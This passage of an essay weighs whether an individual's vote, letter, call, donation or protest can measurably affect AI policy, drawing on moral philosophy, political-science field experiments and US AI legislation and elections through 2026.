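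The same reasoning works for letters. Suppose a legislator reconsiders her position on an AI bill after every 100 letters, and 1,000 people write. She reconsiders ten times, an average of 1/100 of a reconsideration per letter. A writer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 100 chance of sending the letter that completes a batch of 100, so the expected effect of writing is also 1/100 of a reconsideration.

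A writer makes a difference only if the final number of letters is an exact multiple of 100. Kagan points out that treating the hundredth writer as the one who matters is only an approximation. If exactly 1,000 letters arrive before the vote, every writer makes a difference, because with one fewer letter the legislator would have reconsidered nine times instead of ten. If 1,050 arrive, no writer makes a difference, including whoever sent the thousandth letter, because the next letter would have taken its place. A writer who knows nothing about the total should still put the chance of making a difference at 1 in 100.

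Kagan accepts that information can change the answer. A shopper who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day would know that a 67th purchase would not affect the order. Kagan treats such knowledge as rare, and the main dispute is over whether it is rare in practice.

### The chance of deciding an election

An election has a known threshold. One vote can decide a US presidential election only if the winner needs the voter's state for an electoral college majority and the vote in that state is tied. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the chance that a state is needed by the chance of a tie if it is, using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. For example, if those chances were 1 in 10 and 1 in 1 million, each voter in the state would have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election.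 That was roughly the chance they found for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. The average for voters nationwide was 1 in 60 million.

About 300 million people lived in the United States at the time. If the better candidate would have been worth $100 more to the average American, electing that candidate was worth $30 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500, and a 1 in 10 million chance is worth $3,000. Either is a good return on an hour spent voting. In general, the large population roughly offsets the small chance. Parfit made the same calculation with an older estimate of 1 in 100 million and a population of 200 million, and concluded that voting is worthwhile if the better candidate benefits the average person by more than half of what the voter gives up to vote.

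The argument works only for people who care about others. A voter who counted only her own $100 would expect to gain a tiny fraction of a cent. The argument also depends on where the voter lives. Gelman writes elsewhere that voting for president may not be worth the time in states such as Utah, Wyoming and Massachusetts, although close local races may still make voting worthwhile.

Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) gives a simple lower bound on the chance that one vote decides an election with a single level, such as a race for one seat. It requires the number of voters, the underdog's chance of winning, and the assumption that the likelihood of each vote share rises to one peak and then falls. With n voters, about n/2 of the possible totals give the underdog a win. If the favourite's most likely result is on the winning side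 of a tie, a tie is at least as likely as any of those totals. The chance of a tie is therefore at least the underdog's chance of winning divided by n/2. In a congressional district with 300,000 voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, that is 1 in 750,000. This is 80 times the average for a presidential election, but if a voter cares about one bill, the result also depends on whether the bill gets a majority in the House, where the winner is only one of 435 members.

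#### When the candidates barely differ on AI

Someone voting on AI risk would replace the $100 with the difference between the candidates on AI. If electing one of them would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, that would save 8 million lives in expectation. A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election would then save about 0.13 lives in expectation. Some of the most effective health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the vote would do as much good as donating nearly $700 to one of them.

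If the candidates differ by only one in a million, the same vote is worth about 1/7,500 of a life, or 67 cents, even though the chance of deciding the election is unchanged. The vote is also worth less if the voter is unsure which candidate is better, just as a project is worth less if it is unclear whether it will help or harm.

In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Richard Chappell complains that people often confuse these two doubts. He describes friends who claim that a vote makes no difference. When he shows them that this is wrong, they start doubting which candidate is better, without noticing that they have changed the argument. The doubt about candidates is more serious for AI. A voter can look up roughly how close a race is, but few candidates have said enough about frontier AI for anyone to estimate how their election would affect the risk. A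 contest within one party may offer a clearer choice than the general election that follows.

### When one letter does much less than the average

Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues against inferring the expected effect of one act from the average effect. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One sale could therefore cause him to print 5,000 more shirts, and someone who applied Kagan's argument carelessly would conclude that each customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing this. But given Richard's sales record, the total will almost certainly not be 18,001. The unsold shirts act as a buffer, so the expected effect of buying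 one shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks that real supply chains are like this, because shops and wholesalers always have some surplus meat. He argues that the buffer's reliability matters, not its size. People can't know the exact count, but they only need to be confident that it will be nowhere near the threshold.

A legislator's office could have such a buffer. Suppose the legislator will reconsider only if at least 800 people write before the vote. Past campaigns suggest that the total will follow a bell curve centred on 400 and will fall between 300 and 500 about two-thirds of the time. The chance that exactly 799 other people write is then about 1 in 700,000, roughly 900 times lower than the 1 in 800 from dividing one decision by 800 letters.

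If the writer knows less, so that the total has a two-thirds chance of falling between 200 and 600, with the same centre, the chance of tipping the decision rises to about 1 in 3,700. Knowing more can also strengthen the case for writing. If organisers expect about 750 letters, give or take 100, each writer has about a 1 in 280 chance of tipping the decision, nearly three times the simple average. Budolfson's objection therefore shows that the same hour can be worth thousands of times more in one place than in another, not that individuals are generally powerless.

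#### Noise and timing

Budolfson also argues that institutions lose track of small signals. Switching off the lights at home changes a meter reading by an amount that disappears when the power company adds up and rounds its readings. This part of his case is weaker, because rounding is a series of thresholds. If an aide reports the number of letters to the nearest hundred, one more letter leaves the reported number unchanged 99 times out of 100 and raises it by 100 the other time, so on average it raises the number by one.

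Random error has a similar effect. Let R(n) be the probability that the legislator reconsiders when n letters arrive. The expected effect of the next letter is R(n + 1) − R(n). Adding up these differences for a campaign of N letters gives R(N) − R(0), the effect of the whole campaign. A miscounting aide spreads this effect over more letters but doesn't remove it. If the campaign makes reconsideration more likely, at least one letter must have an expected effect above zero. Budolfson can still reply that R might be flat at every total a campaign is likely to reach and rise only at much higher totals.

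The same calculation answers a common objection to voting, which is that courts and recounts would settle any election that came down to one ballot. They probably would, but each extra ballot would still slightly change a candidate's chance of winning the recount or lawsuit. Over hundreds of possible near-ties, these changes add up to about the same effect as one ballot deciding a clean tie.

Timing can matter more than noise. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Julia Nefsky reports another of Budolfson's arguments, about driving. If one car trip pushes the world's emissions over a dangerous threshold, somebody else's trip would have done so a moment later, so staying at home achieves almost nothing. Nefsky answers that emissions may one day peak, and then the final total will matter. Similarly, if a legislator can change her mind at any time, one more letter may only bring forward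 a change that was coming anyway. But if she has to vote on Friday, no later letter can make up for one that wasn't sent, so one more letter by then could change her vote.

To use Kagan's calculation or Budolfson's, a person needs to know roughly how the decision depends on the number of people who act, what the total is likely to be and how uncertain that is, and whether there is a deadline. For elections, the rules are public, polls give a rough idea of the total, and the date is fixed. Budolfson acknowledges that voters arguably don't know the size of a lead reliably enough for their chance of changing the result to be negligible. Much less of this information is public for a legislator's office, so the experiments on contacting legislators in the next section are more useful than a guess at the threshold. An AI company deciding whether to delay a model may have no known threshold or deadline,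 which makes a general appeal to it more like buying one of Richard's shirts than like voting.

### Effects without a sharp threshold

Nefsky's main objection is that some collective results have no point at which one more act makes the difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she writes that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have such a small chance that, for practical purposes, they make no difference.

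Parfit's example of the drops of water shows how this might happen. In the version in Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst. The people can pour their water into a cart, which will share it equally among the men. One pint gives each man about a drop, and no man can feel the difference it makes, but all the pints together relieve their thirst.

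Kagan denies that such cases are possible. He considers a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which supposedly adds too little current for the victim to notice. Asked whether he is in pain, the victim answers "no" when no switches are on and "yes" when all of them are. Somewhere in between, one switch must change his answer. That switch makes a difference he can feel, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

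A critic can reply that "in pain" has no exact boundary. The victim's answer has to change somewhere, but that may show only that he had to draw a line, just as someone removing grains from a heap of sand must at some point say it is no longer a heap. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky has found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false. Parfit avoids the problem by holding that pain can become slightly less bad without the sufferer noticing, so each pint does a tiny amount of good to each of a great many men.

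This dispute matters less for AI policy than for the thirst example. "The public treats AI as a priority" is as vague as "heap", and no single conversation makes it true. But vague public concern can still change the probability of definite events, such as a bill passing, a regulator blocking a model, or a catastrophe happening, and a small change in probability counts even if nobody notices it. Nefsky notes that the problem can also arise for petitions and protests, because it is hard to believe that one signature changes a government's decision. When the decision has a definite outcome, though, that is a doubt about the size of the chance, which is the issue Budolfson raises.

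Nefsky has a further objection that applies even if the chances are large enough. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives a large car for fun every Sunday, with Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If the expected harm of one trip is enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, an equally polluting trip by Green is also wrong, which seems too strict. Similarly, if an hour spent on AI risk is worth more than an hour of rest, the calculation appears to imply that a person should spend every free hour on AI risk. This is a good objection to treating expected value as a complete account of duty, but it matters less for someone who has already set aside an evening a week and is only choosing how to spend it.

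Nefsky proposes that an act can help bring about a result without itself making the difference between one outcome and another. This could explain why people should pour in their pints even if no pint makes a difference anyone can feel. But the proposal doesn't measure how much one contribution helps, so a donor can't use it to work out whether $1,000 does more good for AI safety or for volcano monitoring. For that, the donor still needs to estimate the counterfactual effect of each donation.

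### Whether to ignore very small chances

Someone can accept the arithmetic and still think that a 1 in 60 million chance is too small to base a decision on. Expected value gives strange advice in extreme cases. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. However unlikely this is, the stranger can promise enough lives to make handing over the wallet look like the better choice. A rule that ignores chances below some cutoff avoids this problem.

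Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls such rules discounting and notes that they solve other problems too. Some moral theories absolutely forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person. Without a cutoff, such a theory might forbid driving to the shops, since any drive has some chance of killing someone.

People may also have reason to discount very long odds because they can make only a few such bets. Average results tend towards the expected value over enough similar bets, but someone who spends a whole career on a 1 in 10 million chance will almost certainly achieve nothing by it, and might reasonably prefer smaller but surer benefits.

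#### The trouble with a cutoff

Parfit's reply, first made in a letter published as *Correspondence* (1981), uses the example of a nuclear engineer. It may be sensible to ignore a one in a million chance of killing one person, but hardly anyone thinks an engineer should ignore the same chance of killing a million people. In *Reasons and Persons* he adds that a reactor has many components. If each has a one in a million chance per day of causing a catastrophe by failing, and an engineer ignores every chance that small, then 10 reactors with 1,000 components each run this risk a million times in 100 days. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63%.

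The engineer could avoid this by adding up the chances before applying the cutoff, but then somebody has to decide which chances to add together. Seat belts are an example. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles, and a belt roughly halves the risk to someone in a front seat. Wearing one on a ten-mile drive therefore has about a 1 in 20 million chance of saving the driver's life, while wearing one over 50 years of driving 13,000 miles a year has about a 1 in 300 chance. A driver who applied a cutoff of one in a million would ignore the belt if she considered each trip separately, but would wear it if she considered a lifetime of trips together.

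Any cutoff is also arbitrary, because it gives full weight to a chance slightly above it and none to a chance slightly below it, even though the evidence for the two may be almost identical. If every voter applied a cutoff of one in a million to a presidential election, nobody in the states that Gelman and his colleagues studied would have a reason to vote to affect the result.

#### Whether AI work falls below the cutoff

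A letter about an AI bill has to succeed at several steps. Suppose it has a 1 in 100 chance of making a legislator reconsider, that reconsidering has a 1 in 20 chance of changing her vote, and that her vote has a 1 in 500 chance of deciding the bill. The letter then has a one in a million chance of changing the law. That is higher than the chance that a single vote would decide the presidential election in the closest states of 2008, and about 20 times the chance that a seat belt saves a life on a ten-mile drive.

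If the law would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, the letter has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing one. Ignoring chances below 1 in 10 million would keep the letter's effect on the law but discard its effect on the catastrophe, which is the reason for wanting the law. A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 8 billion lives equals 0.8 expected lives saved, as much good as giving $4,000 to the health charity. This result should make the writer suspicious of the invented inputs. If the office has the buffer described earlier, the first step's chance is about 7,000 times lower than 1 in 100, and the letter is worth less than a dollar.

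The suspicion is a reason to look for better evidence, not to ignore all small chances. Gelman and his colleagues based their estimate of 1 in 60 million on polls and state forecasts, so it is tiny but has a sound basis. Nobody has comparable data for most of the steps between a letter and a safer AI system. The mugger has no evidence, and handing over the wallet is about as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. Nefsky similarly argues that a car trip might prevent a distant storm just as easily as set one off, so the two possibilities cancel out. A letter asking for compulsory safety tests is at least meant to make AI safer, though its author may be wrong about whether the tests would help.

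The chance of influence also varies widely between people. An adviser who drafts the bill may have a 1 in 100 chance of changing what it requires, which is above any plausible cutoff for ignoring small chances. However, someone else might have drafted the bill just as well.

Even for a letter writer, a cutoff would not favour work on asteroids over work on AI. Ord's figure for asteroids and comets is thousands of times lower than the tournament medians for AI, even before accounting for how much of the risk one person could remove. Any cutoff that excluded one person's effect on AI risk would therefore also exclude one person's effect on the risk of extinction by asteroid, by a wide margin. A cutoff would be less of an obstacle to work on magnitude 7 eruptions, which are far more likely. A donation towards monitoring one volcano might help to save lives that people could later count.

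## How to judge influence through votes, campaigns and donations

Political scientists have measured the effects of letters, donations and protests, though on issues other than AI. Their best method is the field experiment, in which researchers arrange for constituents to contact a randomly chosen group of legislators, then compare that group's votes with those of the other legislators. Because the group is chosen at random, a large difference in voting is probably due to the contact.

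### Contacting legislators

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University has run two such experiments. In the first, supporters of a smoke-free bill in New Hampshire emailed randomly chosen state legislators, who received about three emails each. The share voting for the bill was about 20 percentage points higher among these legislators than among the rest. *Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023) offers this experiment as a guide for people with a cause. A New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails there are equivalent, per constituent, to about 760 in a US House district.

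The second was in Michigan in 2011. A consulting firm phoned voters, described a bill requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy, and offered to connect supporters to their state legislator. Bergan and Cole (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015) had randomly assigned each legislator a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

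The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most bills that a handful of calls is enough to influence them. The anti-bullying bill got little news coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it, so he expects smaller effects on well-publicised, polarising issues. A call about an AI bill therefore probably has the most effect when the bill is obscure and few other people are calling.

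Contact may work by telling legislators something they didn't know. Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* Before a special session in 2008, they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Coppock later reanalyzed the data and claimed that the information had also spread to like-minded colleagues, which nearly doubled the estimated effect. He withdrew that claim in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding an error in his code, but the original result doesn't depend on it.

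Expert arguments seem to have less effect. In four later experiments in two state legislatures, three lobbyists, one of them a citizen advocate, explained pending bills to randomly chosen legislators. This had no clear effect on whether the legislators publicly supported the bills. A person writing to a legislator about AI may therefore do better to say that she lives in the district and will vote on the issue than to explain how AI systems could escape control.

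Several things weaken the case for writing to legislators. Bergan warns in *Contacting your legislator?* that legislators may discount opinions they disagree with. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports that ten thousand emails now cost a campaign about as much as one hundred, and that legislators' offices receive so many form letters that staff have had to find new ways to process them. Contacting a politician is also fairly common. The economist Lucy Page cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had done so in the past year.

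#### What a call to Congress might achieve

If 22 calls raise the chance of a yes vote by 12 percentage points, each call adds about half a point on average. A member of the Michigan House represents about 90,000 people and a member of the US House about 760,000. If the number of calls needed grows in proportion to the number of people represented, it takes about 185 calls to move a member of Congress by 12 points, so one call has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of changing that member's vote. This is close to the 1 in 2,000 chance invented for the letter in the earlier example, so that figure was at least plausible. If the chance that one vote decides the bill is again 1 in 500, a call has about a 1 in 800,000 chance of changing the law.

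This estimate is probably too optimistic for AI. If polarisation and more mail cut the effect to a tenth, the chance falls to 1 in 8 million. The estimate also comes from organised campaigns, so it may not apply to someone who calls alone about a bill that isn't near a vote.

### Donations

Donating can make it easier to meet politicians. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. These members had all donated to political campaigns, but only a random third of the offices received emails calling them "local campaign donors". The emails to the rest called them "local constituents". *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports that the member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to attend in 12.5% of the offices told they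 would meet donors and 2.4% of the others.

Those percentages represent about eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the exact ratio is uncertain, though the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Roughly half the offices in each group agreed to a meeting of some kind, but constituents nearly always met junior staff. The emails did not say that the donors had given to that particular politician, so a small donation to any campaign might help someone get a meeting with more senior people.

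The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and Congress never voted on it.

In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. A donor who cares about AI would usually do better to give to a candidate in a close primary than to the same party's nominee in the general election.

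### Protests

A large protest may simply reflect opinions that would have changed votes anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to separate the effect of protests from the effect of existing opinions. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States, and rain kept people at home in some places. The study compared counties that had the same chance of rain but different weather on the day.

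Where it stayed dry for the first rally, more people came, the local movement grew stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Each extra protester added several Republican votes, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. This is probably because people recruited at the rally kept organising for the next year and a half.

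Several hundred thousand people attended the Tea Party rallies, and an established party was ready to benefit. The AI protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, so a new protester might contribute more by later becoming an organiser than by adding one more person to the crowd.

Violence could undo the benefit. Transformer reports that on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI. The activist group PauseAI, whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack. In *Agenda Seeding*, Omar Wasow (2020) found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Democrats and that violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. Keeping protests peaceful therefore protects the movement's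 influence as well as the people it targets.

### Whose preferences become policy

All this assumes that governments respond to ordinary voters. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years and compared the results with the views of middle-income people, high-income people and major interest groups. Once they accounted for the views of high-income people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to what the government adopted.

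Others dispute how much this shows. Middle-income and rich Americans mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell statistically whose support mattered. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%. That is far from rule by the rich, although the middle may sometimes win only because an interest group agrees with it.

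Gilens and Page also found that even when about 80% of Americans wanted a policy change, they got it only about 43% of the time. This finding is harder to dispute than their other one. Opponents can stop a bill at many points in the American system, so public opinion is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. A poll showing a large majority for AI regulation is therefore weak evidence that regulation is coming.

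### The record on AI

#### California's first bill and its second

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. It would also have let the state sue developers over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

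Supporters and opponents had both commissioned polls, which reached opposite results because they described the bill differently. Newsom could therefore veto it without clearly defying the public. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's California law on safety plans and incident reports, which leaves out most of the first bill's tougher provisions.

The earlier bill's defeat may have made SB 53 possible. After the veto, Newsom appointed experts to advise him, and Wiener drew on their report. But the main supporters of SB 53 were a few small advocacy groups, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Its passage is better evidence for the influence of a determined legislator and a few dozen professionals than for the influence of mass letter-writing. A donor could support such groups, and a voter could have helped elect Wiener.

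#### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, along with child-safety groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. But the campaign still changed the outcome, since the House had already passed the ban and the ban's supporters were negotiating a weaker version until a day or so before the vote. It's the clearest public victory over the AI industry so far, and it fits Gilens and Page's pattern, because the winners only had to block a proposal. Most of them wanted to protect children,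 artists or the powers of state governments, and few were mainly worried about losing control of AI.

The victory also gave the campaigners more to defend. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override them, as The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) describes.

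#### New York's law and the White House accord

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that weakened it, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its main author in the state assembly was Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress became the most expensive AI contest of 2026.

These state laws are achievements, but they do little to stop a catastrophe in progress. California gives companies fifteen days to report a critical incident, and The Progressive argues that no government body can act on the report. It calls on Congress to authorize officials in advance to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.

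The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. It came after a summer of AI-enabled hacks and growing public concern, so public pressure may have helped produce it. If so, the pressure led to a promise the companies were willing to make. The accord could lead to a law later by making outside audits normal, or delay one by letting politicians claim they have already acted.

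### The 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which donors spent large sums specifically to influence AI policy. The money came mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot donate to candidates.

The Public First network, whose funders include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter regulation and says it spent over $63 million. An opposing network, Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit reports that ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled.

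That gives success rates of 59% and 85%, but neither figure measures influence. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing likely winners can still earn goodwill, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that it might help secure meetings, but the winners don't always agree with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida after declaring his support for state AI regulation.

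#### Alex Bores's defeat

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores, and he lost. His loss is weak evidence that the industry can end the career of anyone who regulates it, because Public First spent about $15 million on his side, nearly twice as much. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Both men supported regulation, so the result may have little direct effect on policy.

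The race had larger effects elsewhere. It mobilised people worried about AI, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Another major donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the network. The attack on Bores may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped, which fits Leicht's warning that visible political money provokes a backlash. Public First is an even bigger spender and risks the same backlash.

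#### AI or the national swing

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. South Carolina's Senate race seems to support this. Leading the Future spent over $4 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, but she lost the heavily Republican state to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

But Democrats did well almost everywhere. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists Democratic Senate victories in Texas, Kansas and Iowa. It lists no AI money in Texas, $81,000 in Kansas and $171,000 in Iowa. A swing large enough to win those states could have won South Carolina too. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including some on Public First's side, so party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's view of AI.

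A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats in similar districts who didn't. If the first group gained more votes than the second, relative to the previous election, campaigning on AI would be a plausible reason. The comparison would still be imperfect, because candidates talk about AI where they expect the issue to be popular.

Local ballot measures avoid part of the problem, since voters judge the issue instead of a party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Either count shows strong opposition, though people organise such votes only where they think they can win.

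#### What a donation bought

Suppose Public First's $63 million changed the result of two contests, or one for every $31.5 million. Each $1,000 donated then had about a 1 in 31,500 chance of changing who holds a seat. That is about 24 times the chance of one vote in the earlier example of a close congressional district, which was 1 in 750,000. If the money changed no results, it bought only whatever influence the group gained by showing that it could spend.

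Races also differ widely from the average. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of the main beneficiaries of Public First's spending, narrowly won her primary, and close primaries are where campaign money is most likely to affect the result. A small donor can look for such a race early and give directly to the candidate. Candidates often pay less than super PACs for television advertising, so a dollar given to them buys more airtime.

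### How much voters care about AI

Voters are uneasy about AI, but it ranks low among their priorities. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Two months earlier, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. An organisation that Bores had founded commissioned the poll and would have liked AI to rank higher, so the low ranking is more believable than a high one would have been.

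The exit poll doesn't show that voters fear a catastrophe, since someone can expect AI to do more harm than good because of scams, job losses or electricity bills. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress describes a 73-year-old watermelon grower who worried that "rogue bots" might kill everyone, but most of the concerns in the article are more everyday. A third of the questions at one of the candidate's town halls were about AI, although people who attend political meetings aren't typical voters.

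Concern about AI is growing, particularly among young people. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* cites a Gallup poll in which 47% of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. It adds that the incoming Congress has signalled it is eager to legislate. That Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the election will change policy.

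Even if Congress is eager to act, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats have 56, so at least four Republicans must agree before a veto becomes an issue. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes after the election. His network can win by persuading a few senators not to support a bill, while Public First needs all 60 votes to pass one.

### Whether opposing data centres makes a catastrophe less likely

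Most public activism on AI is about data centres and jobs, so a person worried about catastrophe has to decide whether to join in. The most direct argument for joining is that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, which local opposition to data centres can restrict.

The effect on timing is probably small. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, cutting the available computing power by 10% delays a training run of a given size by about four weeks, and halving it delays the run by six months. If a town turns a company away, the company can also build elsewhere, perhaps in a country with weaker safety rules. A four-week delay would be useful if researchers or governments used the time well, but one town's decision would account for only a tiny part of it.

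A second argument is about alliances. Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, conservative campaigners who work to bring Republicans, parents and religious leaders into the movement for safer AI, defend data-centre protests as a way to build a coalition that will later support regulating superintelligence. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, their interviewer, Shapira, doubts that protests and gradual legislation will lead to such regulation quickly enough. The Senate vote of 2025 gives the Steinhausers' view some support, since a coalition with many different motives won. But its members all wanted the same vote from the Senate, whereas people who oppose a data centre because of noise or water use may stop campaigning once the company moves away.

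Worry about jobs has the same weakness. A government could respond with retraining, wage insurance or a tax on automation, and none of these would stop a company from building a system it can't control. A rule that slowed the automation of AI research would be more relevant, because systems that improve their successors could leave people less time to notice mistakes. Neither cause does much to prevent a seizure of power unless it also limits who controls the most capable systems.

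AI could also become a party issue. Dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry, and if Republicans come to see regulation as a Democratic cause, the necessary Republican votes will be harder to find. Bergan expects smaller effects on polarising issues, and this would then apply to letters about AI. Opposition to data centres is therefore most useful to someone worried about catastrophe when it recruits people from both parties and organisers ask them to support further measures, such as compulsory safety tests.

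### Wiblin's advice to ordinary people

Wiblin recommends speaking to friends and colleagues, posting on social media and contacting representatives. The evidence for these varies.

#### Talking

His best argument for conversation is that it might lead someone else to work on AI risk full time. He suggests noticing who is already becoming worried and sending them something informative, or explaining one's views to a group chat whose members trust one's judgement. Experiments show that friends influence political behaviour. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested messages on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US elections. Users who saw which of their friends had voted were slightly more likely to vote, and most of the total effect came through close friends.

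That experiment measured turnout, which is easier to change than a person's priorities. Still, talking takes little effort and can reach people whom letters and advertisements miss. The wording may matter too. The Contrarian argues that describing AI as unstoppable discourages people from demanding rules, and recommends describing it as a product that companies make and governments can regulate. To encourage friends to act, it may help to tell them what they could do as well as what might go wrong.

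#### Posting

Wiblin thinks that AI researchers, officials and journalists spend so much time on social media that ordinary people's posts can correct a false impression of public opinion. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) give this some support in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*. They analysed posts by members of the US Congress and by the public in 2013 and 2014, and found that politicians tended to take up subjects after the public did, particularly their own supporters. They couldn't rule out that news events prompted both groups, and the study doesn't show how much difference one account makes. A post that constituents or colleagues will recognise as coming from a real person is probably worth more than many replies to strangers.

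#### Contacting representatives

This is the best-tested of the three, although both of Bergan's experiments involved state legislators and obscure issues. The evidence favours a short, personal message shortly before a vote that says where the writer lives and how the representative should vote. When a relevant state bill is pending, a state legislator is usually the better choice, because state legislators hear from fewer people than members of Congress do, and California and New York have already passed frontier AI laws. A state law covers a smaller area than a federal one, but companies that serve the whole country often have to comply with it.

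These actions take less than an evening a week. Someone with that much time could do more by joining a group that watches for bills and recruits other callers, since the Michigan experiment tested that kind of organised campaign. If she persuades 20 people to call who would otherwise have done nothing, her effect is about 20 times that of calling alone, or somewhat less if they all call the same office.

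### Readers outside the United States

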